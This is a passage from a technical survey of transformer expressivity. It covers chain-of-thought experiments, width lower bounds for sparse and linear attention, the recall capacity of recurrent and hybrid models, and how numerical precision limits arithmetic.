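Feng and colleagues trained three-layer models on examples with steps, and models with three, four and five layers on the same examples without the steps. All the models had an embedding dimension of 256 and four heads per layer, so a three-layer model had roughly 2.4 million weights. They trained each model for 100 passes over its million examples and repeated every run five times. The systems of equations had 3, 4 or 5 unknowns, and the other tasks came in the three sizes given earlier, such as 4, 5 and 6 operators for arithmetic.

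When the three-layer models wrote out the steps, they were almost perfect on every task at every size. A solution to a problem with five unknowns takes about 500 tokens, so even 99% accuracy would mean only about one error in 50,000 tokens, if a single error makes the answer wrong. Without the steps, accuracy was mostly below 60%, even with five layers, and it fell sharply as the inputs grew. Adding layers usually helped.

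Direct prediction did worst on the systems of equations, perhaps partly because each answer has three to five numbers instead of one. A model that got each number right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 51% of systems with three unknowns and 33% of those with five.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the steps in the training data have to be clean. They took expressions with ten operators, deleted a share of the intermediate steps, and replaced one random token in the same share of the remaining ones. A three-layer model trained on this data achieved the following accuracy:

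| Share of steps deleted, and of the rest corrupted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 95.8% |

If the damage affects each step independently, only about one training solution in a thousand is still intact at 30%. (The main text instead describes 30% of the examples as missing a step, which would be much milder.) The small loss is less surprising given that random errors differ from one example to the next. The correct token is still the most common continuation, and the model always writes the token with the highest predicted probability. A systematic error, such as the same wrong product in every example, would be a harder test.

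In the last experiment, they trained a three-layer model on expressions with 1 to 15 operators and tested it on expressions with 16, 17 and 18. It still performed well, which they take as a sign that it had learned the solution "to some extent" and not just memorized the data. For this test they switched from absolute to relative position encoding, so the result doesn't apply to the models in the main experiment. The test is also fairly easy, because each step removes one operator, so even an expression with 18 operators is down to 15, a size included in training, after three steps. A later section covers much harder tests of this kind.

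### What the comparison can and cannot explain

The link between theory and experiment is weak for direct prediction, although Feng and colleagues conclude that their experiments verify their theory. The theorems guarantee only that failure begins at some problem size and give no reason to expect it at four operators. An expression with four operators requires at most four calculations in sequence, and the largest model had five layers. The model also needs layers to work out the brackets, so the layer count doesn't prove that it could express the task, but the theorems leave that possibility open.

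Training difficulties could produce the same pattern. A direct-prediction model gets feedback only on its answer, and in modular arithmetic one wrong operation usually produces an answer that looks unrelated to the right one, so a nearly correct procedure gets very little credit, as with parity. More layers may help because the task needs depth, as the theory suggests, or because a larger model is easier to train. The study reports only test accuracy, and it would help to know how well the direct models did on their training examples. If they fitted those examples, they had memorized answers without learning a procedure that works on new expressions. If they didn't, either no suitable weights exist at that size or training failed to find them.

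The success with steps agrees better with the theory, since the theorems show that suitable weights exist and training evidently produced some. But these can't be the weights from the proof, which needs five layers for arithmetic and a far wider feed-forward network than the trained models had. Feng and colleagues suggest that the trained models may have found better solutions than the ones in the proof.

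The models with steps were also given a complete algorithm for each task in their training data, including which operation to carry out first, what to copy and in what order to fill in the table. They only had to learn a rule for the next token. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn to execute a given procedure over hundreds of tokens, but not that it could discover the procedure. Feng and colleagues leave open whether models can learn such solutions from few worked examples, or from answers alone.

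### Written steps in models with a million parameters

Direct prediction can succeed on tasks of this kind. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with four layers and about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets, and the models often answered correctly without writing out steps. In one task, the model must list the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. For ([]{()}), the answer is ({(. The written steps delete one side branch at a time until only that path remains. In the other task, the model must find the largest group of neighbouring empty pairs with the same parent.

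When every string had the same length and nesting depth, direct-prediction models got at least 98% right on new strings of that kind, even with 128 pairs of brackets. On strings of the same length but a different depth, they got almost nothing right. Limited expressivity is unlikely to explain this failure, since a bracket's depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to that point, and a fixed-depth transformer can count.

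Valle and Reid then trained on many depths (or group sizes, in the other task) and held some back for testing. Each figure is the average accuracy on the held-back values over ten runs, with 32 pairs of brackets per string:

| Values held back | Deepest path, direct | Deepest path, steps | Largest group, direct | Largest group, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 94.6% | 98.7% | 76.9% | 97.3% |
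| The middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| The highest | 50.9% | 66.7% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| The lowest | 39.6% | 21.6% | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Writing out the steps helped most when the values held out of training lay in a wide gap between the training values, or above them. It hurt when the held-out values were the lowest. In the deepest-path task, a shallow string has more side branches to delete, so its solution is longer than any the model saw in training.

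The benefit also depended on how Valle and Reid trained the models. They left random gaps in the position numbers to get the models used to higher ones, and they randomly skipped 15% of the steps in the examples that had steps. Without either measure, when the held-back depths were chosen at random, models with steps scored 59.8% on the deepest-path task and direct models scored 88.9%. With both measures, models with steps scored 95.4% and direct models, to which only the gaps apply, scored 93.6%. Skipping steps thus improved accuracy here, while deleting and corrupting steps together reduced it slightly in the arithmetic test.

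To check whether the models benefited only from having more tokens to compute with, Valle and Reid replaced the content of the steps with dots during training. Accuracy on the deepest-path task fell to 9.8% for randomly chosen depths and below that in every other arrangement, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. But these models also did far worse than models with no steps at all. The dots must therefore have hurt accuracy in some way, and the comparison doesn't show how much extra computation alone would help.

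### Learning to write steps from answers alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model receives a reward for a correct final answer but no guidance on how to reach it. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains that point. The model may write as many intermediate points as it likes, and stops when it writes the end of either chain.

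A transformer of any fixed depth that answers directly fails on this task at some chain length, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. A model that writes out the steps needs only one layer. It can follow the links forward one by one, or move back and forth, mostly backward, as long as it almost never jumps to the other chain. Both procedures get nearly the full reward, so a high reward does not mean that the model uses the efficient one.

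Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer still learns the efficient procedure if enough of its training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also handles starting points further from the end than any it was trained on. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes even after training for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

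This happens because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a random point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries no information about the steps before it. A model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump before getting there, but one that starts next to the end often arrives without jumping, and the reward then favours moving forward.

Experiments with larger models showed a similar pattern. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with three billion parameters, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. They rewarded only correct answers in the required format and tested on problems of difficulty 15:

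| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Easy problems still helped in a control experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. On a simpler version with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward along it.

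This is closer to discovering a procedure than anything in the experiments with supplied steps, but the models did not start from nothing. Qwen had already learned from a large amount of general text, which presumably included many worked solutions. The proof also assumes that the model is already somewhat more likely to step forward along a chain than backward, so training strengthens an existing tendency.

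## How the embedding dimension needed grows with problem size

A standard transformer that writes out its steps can keep the same embedding dimension, D, as problems get longer. Standard attention takes a lot of computation on long sequences, so developers have designed versions that need less. Yang and colleagues proved that, in general, transformers with these versions cannot keep D fixed as problems grow. They then trained models with up to six values of D on LIS, edit distance and arithmetic to see how large D had to be for each problem size.

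### Two cheaper forms of attention

Attention compares the current token's *query* vector, q, with each earlier token's *key*, k, and averages the earlier tokens' *values*, v. In a standard transformer, the weight of each value is proportional to e^(q·k). A sequence of L tokens requires on the order of L² comparisons between vectors of length D, so the compute grows like L²D. Multiplying each token's vector by weight matrices adds on the order of LD² operations.

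A *sparse transformer* compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues analyse a design that GPT-3 also used. It divides the sequence into blocks of B tokens and compares each token with roughly the most recent B tokens and the last one or few tokens of every earlier block. With 400 tokens and blocks of 20, each token is compared with at most about 40 others. For a sequence of L tokens, the design needs the least computation when B is close to √L.

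A *linear transformer* replaces e^(q·k) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. This allows the model to rearrange the weighted sum over earlier tokens:

(φ(q)·φ(k₁))v₁ + (φ(q)·φ(k₂))v₂ + … = φ(q)ᵀ(φ(k₁)v₁ᵀ + φ(k₂)v₂ᵀ + …)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the model can keep a running total of its terms in a table of about D × D numbers, adding one term for each new token and then discarding the token. In this form, a linear transformer is a recurrent network with a state of fixed size.

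| Attention | Cost per layer | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | L²D + LD² | keys and values of all L tokens |
| Sparse, B ≈ √L | L√L·D + LD² | keys and values of about 2√L visible tokens |
| Linear | LD² | a table of about D² numbers |

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the L², so any real saving has to come from computing something other than standard attention. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, proved that every attention operation in a standard transformer needs essentially L² time, assuming a common conjecture about how hard logical formulas are to solve.

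### Counting the bits a model carries forward

The lower bound on D follows from how much information a linear transformer can store about its input. By the time it starts to generate output, it has read the whole input and discarded the tokens, so everything it generates depends on the running totals in its layers. With a fixed number of layers and heads, these totals contain about D² numbers. Under logarithmic precision, each number has on the order of log L bits, so the model's memory is about D² log L bits.

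The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the problem size n. If the memory has fewer bits than it takes to tell the inputs apart, two different inputs must leave the model in exactly the same state. It will then write the same solution for both. If the correct solutions differ, at least one of the two is wrong. The memory therefore needs at least on the order of n bits:

D² log L ≥ c·n, so D ≥ √(c·n / log L)

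for some constant c. When L grows in proportion to n, as it does for LIS, D has to grow like √L, apart from the logarithm.

The argument for the sparse transformer is similar. While generating its output, the model can attend only to the last few tokens of each input block and the most recent tokens, about √L vectors in each group. Each vector has D numbers, so together they hold about D√L log L bits, which must be enough to distinguish all the inputs. D must therefore again grow like √L, up to logarithmic factors.

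Yang and colleagues prove this for *regular* problems, in which any two different inputs give different intermediate results. LIS is not regular, since the lists 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 both have the table 1 2 3. The counting argument still works for LIS because it only requires enough different tables. Any list of 1s and 2s that starts with a 1 is its own table (1 2 1 2 gives 1 2 1 2), so lists of n numbers have at least 2^(n−1) different tables.

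A width of about √L is also enough. For the linear transformer, Yang and colleagues treat the D × D memory as a grid. They cut the sequence into √L blocks of √L tokens and store each token in the row for its block and the column for its place within the block. To fetch a token, attention retrieves the whole row, and the feed-forward network picks out the right column. In the sparse version, the last token of each block collects the contents of its block, so its vector needs room for √L tokens.

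Substituting D = √L into the compute formulas removes the advantage of both variants. The linear transformer's LD² and the sparse transformer's L√L·D both become L², the same as the standard transformer, whose D stays constant. The linear transformer's memory saving disappears too, because it stores D² numbers, and D² now equals L, the number of tokens. These are growth rates, so one design could still need several times less compute than another at any given length.

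### When recent tokens are enough

Arithmetic is easier for both variants because each stage of the written solution depends only on the one before it, so a sparse transformer's window only has to cover the previous stage. Yang and colleagues proved that five layers, five heads and a constant D are enough, with computation on the order of L√L.

A problem is *m-local* if each written token depends only on the m tokens before it. A sparse transformer with blocks of about m tokens can solve any such problem with constant width, and the computation required grows like mL.

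Even if its later steps are local, a linear transformer has to hold the whole input when it begins to write, so D² must grow at least like n, and D at least like √n. The bound looks weaker in arithmetic because the output is longer. L grows roughly like n², so √n is only about the fourth root of L. The general theorem for linear transformers assumes that m is proportional to n and gives D ≥ √m, which is equivalent. Whether any linear transformer can solve these problems at that width is an open question.

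LIS is the least local of the three tasks, since the model may have to look back over the whole sequence to compute a single entry. In edit distance, each entry depends on three neighbouring entries, all within about one table row of it. The table is roughly square, so a row has about √L tokens, or a little over 20 when L is 506.

Yang and colleagues classify edit distance as local for this reason, but it does not fully meet their definition. Each entry also depends on two letters of the input, which is at the start of the sequence and hundreds of tokens back by the end. The model therefore has to keep both strings in memory until it finishes. The strings are short, with about 2√L letters between them. For a linear transformer, the same counting argument as for arithmetic gives a lower bound on the embedding dimension near the fourth root of L.

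### What the trained models needed

Yang and colleagues trained standard, sparse and linear transformers with three layers and four heads. They tried widths of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 for LIS and edit distance, and the same widths up to 512 for arithmetic. Each task had the four sizes listed earlier, with L up to about 505. The sparse models used blocks of 8 tokens at the two shorter lengths and 16 at the two longer ones. They kept the learning rate the same at every width.

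Standard transformers solved every task at every size with an embedding dimension of 128 or 256. The two variants generally needed a larger dimension, and in most cases it rose with the length. The rise was steepest for LIS, as the theory predicts. With a large enough dimension, nearly every combination of model and task reached close to 100% accuracy. The sparse transformer on LIS was the exception. It kept improving as the dimension grew but did not fully solve the task even at 1,024.

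That exception may be due to too few layers rather than insufficient width. In Yang and colleagues' proof, a sparse transformer uses three attention layers to fetch one distant token: one to put each token's content in its own slot, one to collect a block, and one to reach the block's last token. The trained models had three layers in total. A deeper sparse model might solve LIS at a smaller width, but the only experiment with five layers was on edit distance, where the results were similar to those with three.

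To test locality, Yang and colleagues changed the edit-distance task so that steps depended on more recent tokens. Both variants needed less width on the changed task. This is better evidence than the comparison between LIS and edit distance, because those tasks differ in much more than locality, including the number of input tokens at a given L. But Yang and colleagues do not describe the change itself, so the new task may also have been easier in other ways.

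### What a grid of doublings can show

The theory predicts how fast D must grow, and here the grid is too coarse to help much. Each width is twice the one before. For LIS, L rises from 83 to 503, which is about sixfold:

| If D grows like | Predicted increase from L = 83 to 503 | Steps on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | none | 0 |
| log L | 1.4-fold | 0.5 |
| the fourth root of L | 1.6-fold | 0.6 |
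| √L | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| L | 6.1-fold | 2.6 |

A one-step increase in the required width is consistent with any of the three middle rows. The results therefore support the theorem's claim that the variants need more width for longer problems, but not its claim of square-root growth. Testing the exponent would require finer steps in D, a much wider range of lengths, and several training runs per cell so that one failed run does not change the threshold.

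The most precise results are for arithmetic, where Yang and colleagues report the smallest amount of computation that achieved more than 90% accuracy. They give it in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations. These figures also reveal the widths. A layer has 4D² weights in its attention matrices and 8D² in its feed-forward network, so three layers have 36D². Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 72·L·D² operations for the sequence. All twelve published figures match this formula to within about 5% for some width on the grid. The next width up or down would change the result by a factor of four, so there is little doubt about which width each figure belongs to:

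| Model | L = 87 | L = 221 | L = 355 | L = 505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.027 (D = 64) | 0.266 (128) | 0.426 (128) | 0.605 (128) |
| Sparse | 0.106 (D = 128) | 1.055 (256) | 1.690 (256) | 2.399 (256) |
| Linear | 0.422 (D = 256) | 4.220 (512) | 6.756 (512) | 9.584 (512) |

On arithmetic, the implied widths weaken the case that the variants scale differently from the standard transformer. The variants needed a different amount of width, but all three models needed twice as much at L = 221 as at L = 87, and none needed more at greater lengths. The standard transformer's increase does not contradict the theorem that a constant width can suffice for it, since a width of 128 was enough at all four lengths.

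The figures also omit the computation for comparing every pair of tokens, which the sparse and linear variants are designed to reduce. At L = 505 and D = 128, these comparisons would add about 0.39 GFLOPs to the standard model's total, but the published 0.605 is barely above the 0.596 that the formula gives for the weight matrices alone. Including the comparisons brings the standard transformer to about 1 GFLOP, which is still less than the sparse model's 2.4 and the linear model's 9.6.

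That order would change on longer sequences. If the widths stayed at 128, 256 and 512, the standard transformer would start to need more compute than the sparse one at roughly 2,500 tokens and more than the linear one at roughly 12,000. The linear transformer's width would eventually have to exceed 512, because the bound for arithmetic grows like the fourth root of L, but the minimum width doubles only when the sequence becomes 16 times as long. The experiment therefore shows that sparse and linear attention did not reduce compute on arithmetic at around 500 tokens, but it provides little evidence about the longer sequences they were designed for.

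### Whether memory was the limit

Putting actual bit counts into the counting argument also gives the point where failure must begin. The narrowest linear transformers in the grid had D = 32. Their three layers and four heads stored 864 numbers in total, or about 27,600 bits at 32 bits each. The longest LIS inputs had 250 numbers with 150 possible values each, or about 1,800 bits, so even the narrowest model had about 15 times the memory needed to store the list. The theorem therefore rules out none of the widths tested and cannot by itself explain why narrow models failed.

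A more likely explanation is that trained models use only a small part of their memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this with *associative recall*, in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and must return a key's value when that key reappears. Ordinary linear attention and a successor called DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. In a second task, copying random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, models reproduced about one token for every 30 numbers. Each token contains 12 bits, so the models stored about 0.4 bits per number, compared with the 16 or 32 bits that the hardware provides.

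If each value in the model's state holds 0.4 bits, memory would matter in Yang and colleagues' grid. A list of 40 numbers would need about 720 state values, and a list of 250 would need about 4,500. If a single layer with four heads stores the list, it would need widths of about 54 and 134. The smallest sufficient widths on the grid are 64 and 256, so a 2.5-fold increase would appear as two doublings. These estimates are rough because solving LIS takes more than copying the list, and the layers may share the work.

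Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements also test the square root much more directly than the grid does. They used widths of 32, 64 and 128, which gave states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Recall grew roughly in proportion to the state, so doubling D roughly quadrupled the number of pairs recalled, as D² predicts. When they held the state fixed and varied the width from 32 to 512 and the total number of weights from 0.27 to 4.4 million, recall changed comparatively little. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, doubling D also roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the results can't separate the effect of more memory from that of a larger model.

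*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also varied the state size in a smaller experiment, keeping the width fixed. A linear-attention model with a *gate*, which controls how fast old content fades, needed a larger state to recall more pairs, while standard attention had at least 99.9% accuracy in every setting. Ungated linear attention did poorly on 16 and 24 pairs even at its best state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto found the opposite ranking: the ungated model was among the best, and the gated ones were slower to learn. The disagreement suggests that a variant's results depend heavily on how researchers train it.

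Training matters even more in language models. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text and had them repeat a passage, giving them the correct previous token at each step. On 2,048-token passages, the standard transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than if it had not seen the passage. After some training on copying, with the same architecture and state size, it reached 99.8%. The state had been large enough, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it. A linear transformer that fails at LIS may have the same problem, so its failure does not prove that its state is too small.

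### Which newer models the bound covers

Yang and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other efficient designs, and most current ones differ from the two they studied. But the counting argument is more general than their theorem, because it applies to any model that reads the input once and then writes its output from a memory of limited size.

In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) used this generality to establish limits that hold whatever a model writes in its chain of thought. Yang and colleagues' bound, by contrast, assumes that the model writes out a particular table, so a model might escape it by writing something else. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the input cannot solve associative recall, or decide whether a graph is a tree, because it cannot write down parts of the input it has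 lost.

They also trained small versions of Mamba (a recurrent model) and a standard transformer on the tree problem, with graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither could solve it without written steps. With steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could instead write a search query and receive the matching part of the input, both had almost perfect accuracy.

Later designs manage the memory better but do not change how it scales. DeltaNet replaces the old value stored under a key, whereas linear attention adds the new value to it. Gated DeltaNet also lets old content fade. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) show that a linear-attention layer with H heads of dimension d is a recurrent network whose state holds H(d² + d) numbers. Their framework includes Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet. In *Expressivity-Efficiency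 Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved that a stack of recurrent layers is equivalent to one layer with as many bits of memory as the whole stack.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, gives the most general version of this limit. No model can combine fixed work per token, fixed memory size, and recall of a number of facts that grows in proportion to the sequence. Each of the 52 architectures Zhou sorted had at most two of these properties. The remaining option is to enlarge the memory. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) proposes a state with three dimensions instead of two. If all three have length D, the same counting argument lowers the required width from the square root of L to the cube root, but makes the state much larger for any given D.

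*Hybrid* models avoid the bottleneck by combining recurrent layers with a few layers of full attention. The full-attention layers keep the keys and values of all L tokens, so the model can access any part of the input as it writes. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network with a single transformer layer on top can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if it writes out intermediate steps.

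| Design | Memory after L tokens | Does the √L counting bound apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | grows with L | no |
| Sparse, with a fixed pattern | grows with √L | yes |
| Sparse, choosing tokens by content | grows with L | no, since any token remains available |
| Linear attention, Mamba, RWKV, DeltaNet | fixed | yes |
| Hybrid with full-attention layers | grows with L | no |

Hybrids are now common in large language models. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 3 and Olmo Hybrid as examples. Olmo Hybrid has three recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers for every full-attention layer (Merrill, Li and colleagues, *Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). Each recurrent layer stores about 0.55 million numbers, whatever the input length. At 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer in the comparable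 Olmo 3 model stores 67 million, even in a version whose heads share keys and values to save memory.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on short pieces of code. In one task, the model had to recall a single bit from a list. A purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid was perfect and the transformer nearly perfect. Four 32-bit numbers can store 128 bits, so here too the recurrent model failed long before its memory was full. In another task, the model had to follow a long series of swaps between variables. The transformer failed, while the recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect. When the model had to follow the swaps and then use the result to look up a bit, only the hybrid succeeded at every size. So besides saving memory, recurrent layers can add an ability to track changes that fixed-depth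 attention lacks.

At seven billion parameters, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 on a long-context benchmark at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 92.2 against 95.8. The hybrid's recurrent layers replaced layers that attended to only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the comparison does not show that recurrent layers are better than full attention. The two models also used different methods to extend their context. With the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens.

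Theorists have found other limits for hybrids, but these concern direct prediction. The usual test is function composition, in which the input lists the values of two functions f and g, followed by a number x, and the model must immediately give f(g(x)). Eitan and colleagues proved that one hybrid block (a single full-attention layer with recurrent layers around it) needs a capacity of at least about √n when the functions have n values each. Capacity is roughly the width times the bits per number times the number of layers after attention. The limit remains even if the later layers can reuse a few of the tokens that attention ranked highest.

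These limits are far from constraining large models. A block with a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers has a capacity of at least 65,536. If we ignore the theorem's unknown constant, this exceeds √n until n reaches about four billion. Ye and colleagues proved an even weaker limit for hybrids with several full-attention layers. With one such layer, it applies only when the product of heads, head dimension and precision is at most the 1,024th root of n, which is below 1.02 for an input of a million tokens.

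In Eitan and colleagues' experiments, existing hybrids with a single block struggled when they had to apply more than one function. Blocks that could follow a chain of up to four look-ups learned to compose up to four functions. Real models can do several look-ups in sequence because they stack many blocks, and writing out intermediate steps allows more. A model that first writes g(x) needs only one more look-up to find f(g(x)), and the same full-attention layer can do both look-ups.

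## How number precision changes the model size that arithmetic needs

In the tasks so far, every number was a single token, and working modulo 11 kept every result below 11. Ordinary arithmetic has no such limit, and language models usually read and write long numbers a few digits at a time. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out how wide a transformer must be for this kind of arithmetic, depending on how many bits it uses for each internal number. Several of them also worked on the 2023 chain-of-thought study that introduced the standard tasks.

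### Three tasks on strings of digits

The model must answer directly, with no written steps:

| Task | Input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | two numbers of up to n digits | 19 + 987 = 1006 |
| Iterated addition | k numbers of up to n digits | 44055 + 18754 + 905 = 63714 |
| Integer multiplication | two numbers of up to n digits | 382 × 3672 = 1402704 |

In the multiplication task, the experimenter can also ask for only the last l digits of the product. The model writes its answer from left to right, so the first digit may depend on every digit of the input. For example, in the sum 19 + 987, whether the answer starts with 9 or 1 depends on the units column.

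A token can contain several digits. Feng and colleagues group them from the right, so with three digits per token, 13215 becomes 13 and 215. Each token then acts as one digit in base 1000. Their proofs work in every base, so they only had to consider one digit per token.

With the number of layers fixed, they proved the following about the embedding dimension:

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
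|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | O(n²) | constant |
| Iterated addition | super-polynomial | constant |
| Integer multiplication | super-polynomial | O(n²) |

O(n²) means growing no faster than n², and super-polynomial means growing faster than any fixed power of the problem size. The "constant" and O(n²) entries come from explicit constructions, so those widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. The super-polynomial entries are impossibility results, and unlike the earlier theorem about arithmetic expressions, they don't rely on an unproven conjecture.

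### Why adding many numbers needs more bits

Adding two numbers is difficult because a carry can travel the whole length of the sum. In 19 + 987, the units column totals 16 and sends a carry to the left. The tens and hundreds columns both total 9, so each passes the carry on. In general, a column sends a carry to the left if it totals at least 10, or if some column to its right does, with at least 9 in every column between them and in the column itself. A transformer can check this for all columns at once by comparing small numbers and combining yes-or-no answers. None of the values it stores grow with the number of digits, so constant precision is enough.

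When k numbers are added, the digits in one column can total up to 9k. For 1,000 numbers, that is 9,000, which takes 14 bits to store. With logarithmic precision, a single internal number can hold this total. Attention averages the digits in a column, and a later layer multiplies the average by the number of digits.

The carries can now be large too, so the construction groups columns together. For a hundred numbers, it treats each pair of columns as one digit in base 100. A pair totals at most 100 × 99 = 9,900, so the carry into the next pair is at most 99. Adding that carry to the next pair's remainder, which is also at most 99, gives at most 198. Every remaining carry is therefore 0 or 1, so the method for two numbers works.

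With constant precision, the model could try to spread a large total over several neurons. To show that no polynomial number of neurons is enough, Feng and colleagues used majority, which lies outside AC0, the class that limits constant-precision transformers. A small sum shows how addition can answer it:

1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 10

The total reaches 10 exactly when at least four of the seven bits are ones, so the first digit of a two-digit answer gives the majority. A constant-precision transformer of polynomial width that could add arbitrarily many numbers could therefore compute majority, which is impossible. Writing the last digit first would not help, because the last binary digit of a sum of bits is their parity, which is also outside AC0.

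Multiplication hides the same count inside one column. To count the ones in 1 0 1 1, put a zero between neighbouring bits and multiply by a number with ones in the same places:

1000101 × 1010101 = 1 01 02 03 02 02 01

The middle pair, 03, is the number of ones. The theorem depends on the model having to produce this count immediately, so it uses the version of the task that asks only for the last l digits and starts the answer at the middle column. Writing the full product could be easier because its first four entries, 1, 1, 2 and 3, are a running count of the ones, so the model only has to add one bit at a time.

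Writing out intermediate steps would similarly help with iterated addition. A model that writes out each partial sum adds only two numbers at a time, which it can do with constant precision.

### Small models at 32 and 16 bits

To test the theory, Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three or five layers, a width of 256 and one digit per token. They compared float32, a 32-bit number format, with bfloat16, a 16-bit format. They trained each model on 51.2 million examples and tested it on 50,000 more, counting only exact answers as correct. They ran three random seeds and kept the best result.

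Integer addition worked well in both formats:

| Base and format | 8 digits | 16 digits | 24 digits | 32 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 2, float32 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Base 2, bfloat16 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Base 10, float32 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Base 10, bfloat16 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.1% |

Even here, the bfloat16 model made about seven times as many errors on 32-digit decimal numbers.

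For the other two tasks, Feng and colleagues show the results only in graphs. When adding three binary numbers, float32 models stayed nearly perfect, while bfloat16 models declined steeply between 7 and 10 digits. In base 10, float32 models stayed above 90% accuracy and bfloat16 models did poorly. The setup lists lengths of 1 to 4 digits for this base-10 test, but the results mention 10. Bfloat16 accuracy on multiplication dropped sharply at 13 digits in binary. In base 10, it dropped at 3 digits for models with three layers and at 4 digits for models with five.

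The impossibility theorem for iterated addition requires the number of addends to grow, so these results do not test it. With only three addends, a constant-precision transformer can apply the two-number method twice. The running totals also fit in bfloat16, which represents every whole number up to 256 exactly. Three nines and a carry of 2 total 29, and it would take 26 decimal addends for a column to exceed 256.

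Training is a more plausible cause. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes how bfloat16 stores only 7 fraction bits and loses the low-order bits of the smaller number in an addition. Near 0.75, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, so each step would typically change a weight by at most about 0.001. If they stored the weights themselves in bfloat16, many updates would have been too small to change them. Converting the trained float32 models to bfloat16 and retesting them would help separate this effect from a limit on what bfloat16 models can express.

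### Llama at 16 and 4 bits

Feng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a large language model with eight billion parameters. They compared the original in bfloat16 with a version whose weights they had *quantized*, or rounded to a coarser set of values, at 4 bits each. They quantized the weights with AWQ, which rescales the most important ones to protect them from rounding. They also fine-tuned both versions on 60,000 examples for each task. Each test used 1,000 problems, and the prompt forbade written steps.

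Using fewer bits lowered accuracy on every task. In sums of three numbers of up to 9 digits, the accuracy gap widened as the numbers got longer, reaching nearly 20 percentage points. In some cases, the fine-tuned 4-bit model did no better than the original model without fine-tuning.

Length had a much larger effect than that. For reference, Feng and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, without varying their precision:

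| Task | GPT-4o, 1 digit | GPT-4o, intermediate length | GPT-4o, longest | GPT-4o-mini, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two addends | 100% | 97.5% (7 digits) | 93.3% (13 digits) | 44.0% |
| Three addends | 100% | 98.9% (5 digits) | 38.5% (9 digits) | 5.8% |
| Five addends | 100% | 100% (3 digits) | 86.8% (5 digits) | 24.7% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 76.6% (3 digits) | 4.1% (5 digits) | 0.7% |

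The Llama comparison is also a poor match for the theory. Feng and colleagues explain the theoretical limit with a model that overflows when it adds 8 and 9 in a 4-bit format. But AWQ compresses only the weights. The *activations*, the values a model computes as it runs, stay at 16 bits, as Li, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*. The 4-bit Llama therefore has less accurate weights than the original but as many bits for running totals.

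### Whether float32 counts as logarithmic

Feng and colleagues treat float32 as logarithmic precision because 32 is roughly on the scale of the logarithm of 100,000, a realistic input length. This is a modelling choice. Float32 has 32 bits however long the input is, so strictly speaking the constant-precision theorem also applies to it at some very large problem size.

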